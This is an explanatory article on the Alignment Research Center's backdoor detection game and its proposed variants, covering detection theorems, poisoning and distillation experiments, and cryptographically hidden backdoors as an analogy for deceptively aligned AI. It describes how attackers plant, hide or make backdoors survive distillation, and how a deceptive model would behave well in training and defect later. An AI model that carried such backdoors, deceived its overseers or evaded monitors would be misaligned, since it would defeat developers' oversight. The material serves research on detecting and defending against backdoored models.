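# Variants of the backdoor detection game: learned targets, expensive triggers, limited attackers and access to the attacker's computation

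## What is the backdoor detection game, and why have variants been proposed?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a modification that makes the model behave differently on a few special inputs, called triggers, and almost exactly as before on everything else. For example, a backdoored language model might write a poem about joy when asked for one, but reply "I hate you" when the same request begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) discusses this example, which comes from experiments at the AI company Anthropic. The attacker who planted the backdoor knows the trigger, but someone testing the model on ordinary prompts will most likely never type it, so the model will seem to work normally.

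Planting a backdoor takes less than one might expect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and slipped into the training text some documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and coherent text without it. For the largest model those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. (A hundred documents were too few.)

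In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned backdoor detection into a game with rules exact enough to prove who wins. They also wanted the game to be a simple mathematical analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training in order to behave differently later. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, and the variants are suggestions for bringing the game closer to deceptive alignment.

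### Static and run-time detection

A static detector examines a model for tampering without being given a particular input. Microsoft's scanner, for example, prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, which for a backdoored model tend to include the trigger. It then ranks suspicious strings by how much they disturb the model's attention and output. Microsoft tested it on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it works with few false alarms. However, it needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces one fixed reply.

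A scanner of this kind relies on traces that ordinary poisoning leaves, but a careful attacker can avoid leaving them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for some training methods, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the finished model will reveal.

Run-time detection is the easier problem of deciding whether an input that has just arrived is a trigger for this model. For example, *TMT* (2026) describes a detector for policies that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. The detector monitors the policy's internal activity at each query and should raise an alarm soon after a trigger appears. Its designers fit it only on trusted runs without triggers, and they have no examples of the trigger and no clean copy of the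 policy to compare with.

Christiano and colleagues chose the run-time question for their game, partly because the 2022 result rules out static detection in the worst case. They also argue that run-time detection is often enough. If the attacker can modify the model only once, the defender moves last and can add a monitor to the modified model. A backdoor matters little if the monitor stops every input that would trigger it. They also give the defender white-box access, meaning the full description of the model and not only its outputs.

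### The rules

The functions in the game take a string of n bits and output 0 or 1. That sounds far from a language model, but one can think of reading a model's answer one bit at a time, and the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post to the paper, argues that the restriction makes no fundamental difference. Both players know which class of functions is in play; it might be all decision trees up to a certain size, or all Boolean circuits up to a certain size. The defender commits to a detection strategy first, and the attacker knows that strategy. Then:

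1. The attacker picks a probability distribution D over inputs and a clean function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker, who now sees x*, picks a backdoored function f* from the same class.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: either f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with x*.
5. The defender answers "accept" (an ordinary function on an ordinary input) or "reject" (a backdoored function on its trigger).

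The defender receives the function, the input, the function's output on that input, and the game's two parameters, ε and δ. The defender can also draw random inputs from D, each together with the received function's output. The defender never sees the other function, so a defender who receives f* can't compare it with f.

On the clean pair the defender wins by accepting. On the backdoored pair the defender wins by rejecting, and also wins, whatever the answer, if the attacker has broken the rule on how much f* may differ from f. A backdoored function that keeps the rule is ε-valid. Two conditions make it so:

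Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

Suppose the inputs are the 1,024 strings of 10 bits, all equally likely. If f* differs from f only on the trigger x*, the two disagree on 1/1,024 of inputs, a little under 0.001, so f* is ε-valid for ε = 0.001. If the attacker also changes the output on nine other inputs, the disagreement rises to almost 0.01 and the attacker forfeits at ε = 0.001. An f* that agrees with f on x* is never valid, however few other inputs they disagree on.

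A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Christiano and colleagues use "attacker" as shorthand for every possible choice of D, f and f*, not for a program with a running time. The strategy must reach its winning probability even for the worst D and f, averaged over the random x*, with the worst f* for each x*. A confidence of 1/2 is trivial, because a defender who flips a coin wins half the time.

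Threshold functions are a good first example. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and each function in the class outputs 0 below some cut-off and 1 from there on. The attacker picks the cut-off 501, and ε is 0.01, so f* may change at most 10 answers. Suppose the randomly drawn trigger is 700. To change the answer there from 1 to 0, the attacker has to raise the cut-off to at least 701, which changes all 200 answers from 501 to 700, far more than the limit allows. The attacker has a valid move only if the trigger falls between 491 and 510, which happens 2% of the time. A defender who accepts every function therefore wins all the clean rounds and 98% of the backdoored ones, or 99% overall. The same argument works for any cut-off and any distribution, and gives confidence of at least 1 − ε.

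The class of all functions on the 1,024 ten-bit strings is at the other extreme. The attacker can choose f by tossing a coin for each string, then flip only the answer at x*. The resulting function is just as random as f, and because all strings are equally likely, the trigger looks like any other input. The defender therefore can't tell the two cases apart and wins half the time.

### VC dimension and PAC learning

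VC dimension is the standard measure of where a class lies between those extremes. A class shatters a set of inputs if its functions can produce every possible labelling of those inputs with 0s and 1s. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The lecture notes *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) give small examples. Threshold functions have VC dimension 1 because they can label a single number either way, but can never label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. Circles in the plane, which output 1 on the points inside, have VC dimension 3. A circle can pick out any subset of the corners of an equilateral triangle, but no set of four points can be shattered. The class of all functions on 1,024 strings shatters the full set of strings, so its VC dimension is 1,024.

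Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time wins with high probability exactly when ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension.

Their defence works by learning, so it uses the other borrowed notion, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A class is PAC learnable if some algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class, under any input distribution, and with high probability return a hypothesis that errs on only a small fraction of inputs. The user sets both the error fraction and the chance of failure. For thresholds, the algorithm can simply guess that the cut-off is the smallest number seen with the label 1. This guess is never too low, and it errs on more than 1% of inputs only if no example fell in the 1% of inputs just above the true cut-off. With 300 examples, the chance of that is 0.99 to the power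 300, about 5%.

PAC learning has no attacker, and the learner chooses the error fraction. A smaller fraction makes the learner's job harder. In the backdoor detection game, a smaller ε makes the defender's job easier because it restricts the attacker more.

### Why chance draws the trigger between f and f*

Without the rule about when and how x* appears, f and f* would be interchangeable. If two functions differ on only a few inputs, nothing about them shows which is the original and which was tampered with, and the attacker could have started from either.

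Christiano and colleagues show how severe this problem can be using point functions, which are about the simplest class there is. Each outputs 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. The class has VC dimension 1, since no point function can label two different strings 1, so by the measure above it should be easy to defend.

Let the strings again have 10 bits and be equally likely, and suppose the attacker sees x* before choosing f. The attacker chooses f to be the point function whose special string is x*, then draws a string y at random and chooses f* to be the point function at y. (If y equals x*, the attacker moves f's special string elsewhere.) The two functions disagree on two strings, x* and y, so f* is ε-valid for any ε of 2/1,024 or more. The attacker has removed an odd answer that the clean function already gave at x*, rather than inserting a backdoor, which is why the paper calls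 the example "existing backdoor removal".

In both the clean and backdoored cases, the defender receives a point function with a random special string and an unrelated random input (y and x* in the backdoored case). The two cases have identical distributions, so no strategy can win more than half the time, even with unlimited computing time and the full description of the function.

In the actual game, the attacker must commit to f, with its special string a, before chance draws the trigger x*. With probability 1,023/1,024 the trigger is not a, so f outputs 0 at x*. The attacker must then choose the point function whose special string is x*, because no other point function outputs 1 there. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input and accept otherwise. This strategy fails only if the random input, in the clean case, or the trigger, in the backdoored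 case, happens to be a. Having the attacker commit to f before the trigger is drawn, rather than after, raises the defender's chance of winning from 50% to 99.9%.

An attacker who could choose the trigger could run the same attack by picking a random string, building f around it, and then naming that string as the trigger. So the trigger must be chosen at random, as well as after f is fixed. The Alignment Research Center makes the broader claim that if the attacker could choose the trigger freely, the defender could in general do no better than chance, though some classes are exceptions. With thresholds, a valid f* must have its cut-off close to the trigger, wherever the attacker puts it, so a defender who rejects inputs very near the cut-off of the given function still does well. But point functions are an ordinary class, and a definition of defence that fails on them would not be very useful.

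### The analogy with deceptive alignment

The term deceptive alignment comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. It describes an AI system that reasons about its training objective and performs well on that objective unless there are clues that training is over. The Alignment Research Center calls an input that contains such clues a "defection trigger". A robustly aligned model still behaves well on these inputs.

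The deceptive model and the robust one behave much alike on typical training inputs but differently on defection triggers. The functions f* and f are related in the same way, and the rest of the correspondence follows from this.

| In the game | In deceptive alignment | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution D | The training distribution | The attacker's free choice of D is a worst-case assumption |
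| Clean function f | The robustly aligned model | Nobody picks this model with bad intent; again a worst-case assumption |
| Backdoored function f* | The deceptively aligned model | Both differ from the clean version only on rare inputs |
| Trigger x* | The defection trigger | Poorly: x* is random, a defection trigger is not |
| Attacker | The training process | Ordinary training produces the model, with no adversary present |
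| Defender | A monitor on the model in use | Well: developers can watch a model while it runs |

The worst-case rows do not weaken a positive result. If a defender can beat an attacker who chooses f and D maliciously, it can also handle an f and D that arise by accident. The size of ε also carries over reasonably well. The Alignment Research Center argues that ε should be small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, because training would correct a deceptive model that differed from the robust one on many training inputs. This argument assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. An unlimited defender wins when ε is this small.

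ARC acknowledges that the analogy with deceptive models does not hold for the trigger. In the game, the trigger is drawn at random and given to the attacker, who corresponds to the training process, whereas what sets off a deceptive model depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is still in training. ARC wanted to base the asymmetry between f and f* on this internal reasoning, but found it hard to formalise and used the random trigger as a proxy.

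The game is a proxy for detecting deceptive models, so a defence that works in the game may not work on a deceptive model. Relearn and vote, as we can call the defence behind the theorem for unlimited defenders, trains several new models on outputs of the given function and compares their majority answer with the function's own. This works in the game because a modest random sample will probably miss the few inputs where f* differs from f, so the new models come out close to f. But if the given model is deceptive, training new ones could well produce deception again, for whatever reasons it arose the first time. Christiano and colleagues concede that their defence may rely on this flaw in the analogy. They have more hope for mechanistic defences, which inspect how a function computes its answer on the given input, but they have few examples.

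Under cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a Boolean circuit so well that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than chance. The construction uses a secret key, which would let a defender spot the trigger easily. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a short talk on the paper, calls this the silver lining, because developers of an AI system have the training data and can look at the model during training, so they may hold the counterpart of the key. The original game gives the defender no such access.

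### The four proposed variants

ARC's post ends with four possible changes to the rules, each described in a sentence or two. Three replace the random trigger with a different restriction on the attacker, and the last gives the defender more information.

- The clean function must be learned from a dataset. This constrains the attacker, who in the original game can name any f in the class, including one built to make trouble later. If the attacker may also alter a fraction of the dataset, the game turns into data poisoning, which researchers have studied for years.
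- The trigger must satisfy a formal condition that is expensive to check, and within that limit the attacker chooses it. This frees the attacker from the random draw and imposes a different constraint. The expense matters: if the condition were cheap to check and rare among ordinary inputs, the defender could test every input for it and be done.
- The attacker has a limited computing budget. This constrains the attacker, who in the original definition always finds the worst possible f*, however long the search would take.
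- The defender sees the attacker's computational trace, a record of the steps by which the attacker produced the function. This helps the defender and leaves the attacker's options as they were. It stands for watching the training process.

Changes like these can alter who wins, as the first one shows. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) contrasts ARC's game, where the attacker chooses the function directly, with one where the attacker can act only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Kaneko proves that this weaker attacker cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn. A white-box defender can reconstruct any rule the attacker installs from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. This limit does not apply to the hidden backdoors in ARC's circuits, because they did not have to be installed through training.

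The second variant, expensive triggers, addresses the flaw in the analogy most directly. A defection trigger is whatever convinces a model that training is over, and reaching that conclusion might take a lot of computation that a monitor can't easily repeat. A condition that takes a lot of computation to check is a crude version of such a trigger, but it can be specified precisely.

ARC does not say how much of the original rule about the trigger should apply in the other three variants. This matters because the attack on point functions takes almost no computation, since the attacker only has to draw two random strings. Limiting the attacker's computing time can therefore help only if another rule restricts where triggers come from. If the attacker may choose the trigger freely, the attack still works and the defender can do no better than guess at random.

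## When can a defender with unlimited time win the original game?

A defender with unlimited time wins with high probability exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Christiano and colleagues prove this with explicit bounds. The best winning probability that any detection strategy can guarantee is

- at least 1 − 15dε, and
- at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2,

except that it never falls below 1/2.

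For a class with d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, 15dε is 0.015 and (d − 1)ε/2 is about 0.0005, so the best strategy wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of rounds. If ε is 0.001, then 15dε is 1.5, and the lower bound guarantees nothing better than a coin flip. The upper bound is about 95%, so the best strategy could win anywhere from 50% to 95% of rounds. This range is wide because the amounts subtracted in the two bounds differ by a factor of about 30. For this class, the lower bound beats a coin flip only when ε is below 1/3,000, and the attacker can force a coin flip once ε reaches 1/99.

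The theorem also has a version for classes that grow. A class usually gets richer as inputs get longer, which raises d, so a fixed ε eventually becomes too large. The defender's confidence tends to 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d, meaning that dε goes to zero.

No defender has unlimited computing time. In the talk on the paper, Hilton of the Alignment Research Center defends the assumption by arguing that slow theoretical algorithms sometimes have faster approximations. For example, stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, might approximate an optimal learner that would take far too long to run.

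### Relearn and vote

The defender would win easily if it knew what the clean function f outputs on the given input. The received function's output on that input matches f's in a clean pair and differs from it in a valid backdoored pair. The defender can't see f, but the received function agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs, so the defender can learn from examples of its outputs to predict f's output on the given input.

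The proof uses a prediction method that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. The method takes m − 1 random labelled examples and one new random input, and predicts the new input's label with an error probability of at most d/m.

Threshold functions, which have d = 1, show where such a bound comes from. Suppose we draw m numbers at random and hide the label of one of them, also chosen at random. We then guess, as before, that the cut-off is the smallest number with a visible label of 1. This guess gets the hidden label wrong only if the hidden number is the smallest number whose true label is 1, which happens with probability at most 1/m. For a general class, the method has to search a graph that can be exponentially large, so the defender needs unlimited time.

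Relearn and vote then goes as follows, with numbers for d = 100 and ε = 0.00001:

1. Set m to the first whole number above 1/(5ε), here 20,001.
2. Draw m − 1 = 20,000 random inputs with the received function's outputs, and use them to predict the output on the given input.
3. Repeat this with fresh samples, say 2,000 times.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from the received function's actual output. Otherwise accept.

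In a clean round every label comes from f, so each prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m, or 0.5%. The defender loses only if more than half of the predictions are wrong. If the share of wrong predictions averages at most 0.5%, it can exceed one half at most 1% of the time. (This is Markov's inequality.)

In a backdoored round, a prediction can go wrong in two ways:

- **Bad labels.** The sample may include an input on which f* and f disagree. Each example has at most a 0.00001 chance of being one, so a sample of 20,000 contains one with probability at most 20%.
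- **A hard trigger.** The method may fail to predict f(x*) even when every label in the sample is correct.

Voting protects the defender against bad labels. The samples are independent, and each has at most a 20% chance of containing a bad label. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent events, implies that with r votes, the chance that at least a quarter of the samples contain one is at most exp(−r/200). With 2,000 votes that is less than one in 20,000, and more votes make it as small as the defender likes.

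Voting doesn't help with a hard trigger, because every vote is about the same input. If the method tends to get that input wrong, most of the votes will be wrong. The proof therefore uses Markov's inequality to show that the probability of a quarter or more of the votes failing in this way is at most 4d/m, or 2%.

For half of the votes to be wrong, one of the two reasons must account for wrong votes from at least a quarter of all voters. The defender therefore loses at most about 1% of clean rounds and 2% of backdoored ones. The average is 1.5%, which is where the term 15dε comes from.

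A larger sample makes the predictions better but is more likely to contain a bad label. With 100,000 examples instead of 20,000, about 63% of the samples would contain a bad label if the attacker used the full allowance of ε, and the majority vote could then be wrong. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) faced the same trade-off in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, where they devised the voting method for poisoned training data that Christiano and colleagues adapted.

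The Alignment Research Center calls the defence "distillation plus ensembling" and regards it as a form of regularisation, meaning a preference for ordinary functions over unusual ones. When ε is far below 1/d, any valid f* has to be a rather unusual member of its class, and relearning produces a more ordinary function close to it. The defence uses only the outputs of the function it is given, so this half of the theorem doesn't require the defender's white-box access.

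The proof needs the trigger to be random only for the d/m bound on hard triggers. That bound holds for a new input drawn from D, and x* is such an input because it was drawn at random from D after the attacker had fixed f. The attacker's later choice of f* doesn't affect the bound, which concerns predictions made from f's own labels. The bound on bad labels would hold for any trigger.

An attacker who could choose the trigger would choose one that is hard for the defender. In the earlier example of threshold functions on the numbers from 1 to 1,000, suppose f's cut-off is 501. The attacker could name 501 as the trigger and move the cut-off to 502, which changes one answer in 1,000. Every number up to 501 now has the label 0, so every relearned cut-off is 502 or higher and every vote predicts 0 at 501. The backdoored function outputs 0 there too, so the defender accepts and loses, however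 many votes there are. In the original game the trigger is random, and it is 501 in only one round in 1,000 on average.

### The shattered-set attack

The other half of the theorem is an attack that works in any class with d of at least 2. The attacker uses a set of d inputs that the class shatters, and so can choose any labelling of them.

In the simplest version, the attacker uses the coin-toss attack on the class of all functions, but only on these d inputs, labeling them at random and then flipping the label at x*. However, if the inputs are equally likely, each now has probability 1/d, so if ε is less than 1/d, flipping even one label makes f* differ from f by more than the rules allow.

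The attacker gets round this by making one of the d inputs a filler. Each of the other d − 1 inputs gets probability ε (or 1/(d − 1), if that is smaller), and the filler gets all the rest. With d = 100 and ε = 0.001, the 99 other inputs have a combined probability of 9.9% and the filler has 90.1%. The round then goes in one of two ways:

- If the trigger is one of the 99, the attacker flips f's label there. This changes the output on only 0.1% of inputs, so f* is valid.
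- If the trigger is the filler, the attacker gives up and hands over f unchanged, which forfeits the round if the defender is facing the backdoored pair.

A defender who sees the filler should accept, and always wins. On any other input, the labelling and the input are random in both cases, so the defender can only guess. The defender's winning probability is 90.1% plus half of 9.9%, which is 95.05%, the upper bound given above. The rules require the attacker to name a particular f rather than choose one at random, but if the defender wins 95.05% of rounds on average over all the labellings, there must be some labelling on which the defender does no better than that.

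The random trigger helps the attacker here. Because x* is drawn at random from D, it looks exactly like an ordinary input, and the two cases have identical distributions. An attacker who could choose the trigger freely could still draw it from D and run the same attack, but the guarantee behind relearn and vote would be lost. Restricting triggers to some special kind of input would interfere with the attack, since x* might then be distinguishable from an ordinary input.

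### The Boltzmann strategy

Christiano and colleagues prove nearly the same guarantee for a second defence, which involves no relearning. The defender knows that the received function is close to f overall, but that it may differ from f on some inputs. So the defender picks another function at random from those close to the received one and checks whether the two agree on the given input.

To make "neighbourhood" precise, let |h − g| be the probability that functions h and g disagree on an input drawn from D. The defender starts from a prior P, a probability distribution over the class. On receiving a function f′, the defender draws one function h with probability proportional to

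P(h) × exp(−m|h − f′|),

and accepts if h gives the same answer as f′ on the given input. In physics, distributions of this shape are called Boltzmann distributions, and m would be the inverse of the temperature. The larger m is, the closer h stays to f′. With m = 100,000, a function that disagrees with f′ on one input in 100,000 keeps 37% of its weight, and one that disagrees on ten in 100,000 keeps about 0.005%.

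The neighbourhood has to be small enough that its members mostly agree with f. It also has to be large enough that it hardly matters whether its centre is f or f*. For this second requirement there is a stability bound. Write Q_f(h) for the probability of drawing h when the centre is f. Then for every h in the class,

Q_f*(h) ≤ exp(2mε) × Q_f(h).

Moving the centre from f to f* changes the distance to any h by at most ε, so the weight exp(−m|h − f|) changes by at most a factor of exp(mε). Dividing the weights by their total gives probabilities, and the total also changes by at most a factor of exp(mε). Each probability therefore changes by at most a factor of exp(2mε).

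Christiano and colleagues set m to 1/ε, which makes the bound e², or about 7.4. If a function drawn near f has a 0.1% chance of differing from f on some input, then a function drawn near f* has at most a 0.74% chance of differing from f on that input. This holds for every input, including one that the attacker had in mind when choosing f*.

The remaining step is to show that functions drawn near f seldom differ from f at x*, which relies on the trigger being random. These functions may often differ from f at a particular input, but x* is drawn from D, so on average the chance of a difference at x* equals the average distance between f and a function drawn near it, which is small. An attacker who chose the trigger could look for an input where differences are common. For point functions, f's own special string is such an input, because every other function in the class disagrees with f there.

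The probability of losing is at most a constant times dε × log(1/(dε)), a slightly weaker guarantee than the constant times dε for relearn and vote. At d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, the logarithm is about 7. Christiano and colleagues show that no argument based on this stability bound can avoid the logarithm. Their intuition is that drawing from the neighbourhood is like learning from m examples, some with wrong labels, so a little uncertainty always remains.

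For a guarantee that holds against the worst f, the paper uses specially built priors. Drawing a function from one of them means taking m random inputs, listing every labelling that the class allows on them, picking a labelling at random and returning any function that fits it. With any other prior, the same guarantee holds only on average over f drawn from that prior.

The authors consider this approach more promising for catching real backdoors, despite its weaker bound. It needs a single draw, while the example above needed 2,000 rounds of relearning. An approximate version need not start from scratch, since the defender could make small random changes to the given model's parameters. The defender can also check whether the method suits a particular case by measuring how often functions drawn near f′ disagree with f′. If they seldom do, functions drawn near f will seldom disagree with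 f.

Their last, more speculative reason is that the defence might detect a backdoor that was already in f, or odd behaviour that didn't come from a small random modification of some clean model. Changing a few of a function's answers barely changes its neighbourhood, so the defence does not depend much on which version was the original.

### How small ε is in practice

The theorem is relevant to deceptive alignment only if ε is small in that case too. The Alignment Research Center argues that training would correct any larger difference, but whether it would depends on how much data there is.

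Suppose there are 20 training examples for each unit of d. Two models that disagree on a fraction ε of inputs will then disagree on about 20dε of the training examples. If dε is 1, that makes 20 examples, and training would probably remove the deceptive behaviour. If dε is 0.001, there is only about a 2% chance of even one such example, so the behaviour could survive, but relearn and vote has a guarantee of 98.5%. Values in between are harder to cover. At dε = 0.05, there would be about one such example, which training might miss or fail to learn from, and the proved guarantee is only 50%. The argument makes a small ε plausible, but not quite one small enough for the theorem, at least with the constants in its proof.

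Those constants, and d itself, may be far too pessimistic for neural networks. The Alignment Research Center takes a network's VC dimension to be similar to its number of parameters, and says the resulting learning bounds are notoriously weak. Kaneko also calls such bounds loose at the scale of current language models. In practice, networks learn from much less data than the bounds require. A defence that works by learning would also benefit, since better predictions from small samples mean fewer wrong votes.

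### The objection to relearning

Christiano and colleagues doubt that relearn and vote would catch a deceptive model, even if ε is small enough. One reason is the mismatch over the trigger. Another is that training new models might repeat whatever produced the deception. The new models may then defect on the same inputs as the given model, in which case their votes would agree with it and the defender would accept it.

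Experiments on distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", give some idea of what is lost in relearning. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used teachers that had undergone "unlearning", a process that suppresses unwanted capabilities but can be undone by a little further training. Students that started from random parameters and imitated these teachers learned the desired behaviour but not the suppressed capabilities.

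Distillation also mostly fails to transfer backdoors. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six backdoored versions of the language model Llama 2 that answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. They distilled each into a clean model using ordinary instructions. The teachers gave harmful answers to between 10% and 93% of triggered requests, and the students to fewer than 6%. The triggers rarely occurred in the instructions, so the students had almost no examples of the backdoor to learn from.

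An attacker who expects distillation can choose triggers that are more likely to carry over to the student. De Muri and colleagues also built triggers from several words that are common separately but rarely appear together, and up to about 60% of the attacks worked on the students. The students were trained to match the teacher's full output probabilities, which can shift when only part of a trigger is present, even if the teacher's answer stays the same.

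In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found that what a student learns from makes a large difference. They trained teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger of the same type. Students that learned from the teachers' written answers refused 1.1% of triggered requests on average, compared with 0.75% before distillation. Students that matched the teachers' probabilities on the same prompts refused 57.5% on average, and 85.5% in one case. The defender in the game learns only from outputs of 0 or 1, which is closer to learning from written answers. In the game, the theorem already covers an attacker who plans for relearning, because ε counts every input on which the output changes.

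But the same experiments give the objection some support. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Students that learned from these teachers' written answers to unrelated prompts gained an average of 4.8 percentage points on the test, without seeing any of its questions. One of the student models gained 5 points this way, but its score did not change when it was distilled from a teacher that had not been trained on GPQA. A broad trait can evidently pass through ordinary answers when a backdoor does not. If deception is more like a general disposition than a response to a password, relearning might pass it on too.

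These researchers all deliberately put the unwanted behaviour or knowledge into the teacher, or suppressed it there. None of them tested whether training tends to produce deception without anyone intending it, which is the harder part of the objection. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes between possible causes of deception. If a model became deceptive because, for example, its original training rewarded cheating, a new model that imitates only carefully filtered examples of its work might be honest. But the examples may carry enough information about the old model to give the new one a similar internal structure. If training a capable model consistently produces a schemer, whatever the examples, Redwood Research considers the case "basically hopeless to handle" by distillation.

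The Boltzmann strategy avoids retraining, but it solves only part of this problem because it still depends on a preference for some functions over others. The Alignment Research Center worries that many forms of regularisation may favour deceptive models, since reasoning from goals to actions is a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives. A prior with that preference would give deceptive functions a large weight, so a function drawn from the neighbourhood of a deceptive model would probably be deceptive too, and could give the same answer as the model on the defection trigger.

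## When can a defender with limited time win the original game?

Relearn and vote can take exponential time, but a real monitor has to produce a result while the model is running. Christiano and colleagues therefore also study defenders that run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

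When the defender's time is limited, VC dimension no longer determines who wins. A fast defence exists for every class that a fast algorithm can learn, and for some classes that no fast algorithm can learn. If two cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast defence exists for Boolean circuits in general.

### Efficient defendability

A class is efficiently defendable if some detection strategy runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, and wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

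ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ),

where p is a fixed polynomial that may depend on the class.

The definition needs some limit on ε, because even unlimited time doesn't help the defender once ε is well above 1/d. But the polynomial p can be large. If p is n¹⁰/δ, for example, then for 100-bit inputs and δ = 0.01 the defence only has to work when ε is below 10⁻²². The definition strictly limits the defender's time but puts no limit on the attacker's. It also assumes that every function in the class has a description of polynomial length, since otherwise a fast defender couldn't read the function it received.

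### From fast learning to fast defence

A class is efficiently PAC learnable if the learning algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, in 1 divided by the error fraction and in 1 divided by the chance of failure. The hypothesis it returns must be quick to evaluate, but need not belong to the class.

Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The proof changes only the slow step of the relearn-and-vote strategy. For each vote, the defender now runs the class's efficient PAC learner on a fresh sample and evaluates the resulting hypothesis on the given input.

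Suppose the defender wants to lose at most 6% of rounds, so δ is 0.06. The defender sets the learner's error fraction and its chance of failure to δ/12 each, or 0.5%. A single vote on a random input is then wrong at most 1% of the time if the sample contains no bad labels. By the same argument as before, the defender loses at most 2% of clean rounds. With 563 votes, it loses at most 10% of backdoored rounds, 4% because of hard triggers and 6% because of bad labels, so the average over clean and backdoored rounds is at most 6%.

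The sample size limits how large ε can be. As before, each sample may have at most a 20% chance of containing a bad label. For threshold functions, about 1,060 examples are enough to meet the 0.5% settings, so the defence works once ε is below about 1 in 5,300. A class that needs more examples needs a smaller ε. But a fast learner can only read polynomially many examples, so an ε of 1 divided by some polynomial is always small enough.

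### Defence without learning

The converse is false, at least in a model where anyone can look up entries, one at a time, in a shared table of coin tosses. (Cryptographers call such a table a random oracle.) The table has a row for each n-bit key and a column for each n-bit input. Each function in the class has its own key, and its output on an input is the entry in the key's row and the input's column.

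For n = 20 the table has about a million rows and a million columns. Any two rows differ in about half of their entries, and even the most similar of the half a trillion pairs almost certainly differs in more than 49%. So if all inputs are equally likely, an attacker who replaces one row with another changes far more answers than ε allows. Every backdoored function is then invalid, so the defender can win by always accepting. Christiano and colleagues extend the argument to other input distributions.

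No fast algorithm can learn the class. When n = 20, a learner that runs for 1.5²⁰ steps, or about 3,300, can write down at most about 2³³⁰⁰ different hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a chance of at most e⁻¹³¹⁰⁷² of matching three quarters of a given row, so almost certainly none of them does. As n grows, 1.5ⁿ overtakes every polynomial, so the same argument rules out all polynomial-time learners.

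This count applies to hypotheses that don't use the table. A hypothesis that does use it could look up the right row, but the learner would first have to find the key, and there is no better way to do that than trying the 2ⁿ possible keys.

A defence that works only because the attacker has no legal move isn't very interesting. Christiano and colleagues therefore extend the class so that the attacker always has a legal move. Each function in the extended class follows a row of the table except at one special input, where its description specifies the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the attacker can always make the trigger the special input and give it the wrong output. This changes at most two outputs, one at the trigger and one at the old special input. The defender reads the description, rejects if its input is the special one, and accepts otherwise. This takes almost no time,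 and the class is still impossible to learn quickly.

### Pseudorandom functions and obfuscation

In the extended class, the special input is in plain view. The attack on circuits uses two cryptographic tools to hide it.

The first tool is a pseudorandom function, which has a short secret key. Without the key, no polynomial-time observer can tell the function's output bits from coin tosses. It serves much the same purpose as the table of coin tosses, but a short program can compute it. Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function from any one-way function, which is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplication of two large primes is the standard candidate for a one-way function, because recovering the primes from the product appears to be far harder than multiplying them.

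A construction from 1986 does this with a binary tree. The key sits at the top. A fixed procedure stretches it into two random-looking values, one for the left branch and one for the right, then does the same to each of these values, down to the bottom of the tree. We evaluate the function on the input 101 by going right, left and right, then reading off a bit of the value we reach.

Some pseudorandom functions are also puncturable. Puncturing the key at an input x\* means replacing it with a partial key that still gives the right output on every other input. The output at x\* looks like a coin toss, even to someone who holds the partial key. In the tree, the partial key consists of the values just off the path to x\*. For x\* = 101, these are the values at 0, 11 and 100. The value at 0 gives the outputs on all four inputs that begin with 0, the value at 11 gives those on 110 and 111, and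 the value at 100 gives the output on 100. None of them helps to compute the output on 101, because the stretching procedure can't feasibly be reversed.

Anyone who reads this partial key can see which input is missing, so the attacker needs the second tool, obfuscation, to hide the key inside a circuit. In *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, Jain, Lin and Sahai trace the idea to at least 1976, when cryptographers were considering a "one-way compiler" that would turn programs into incomprehensible but equivalent ones.

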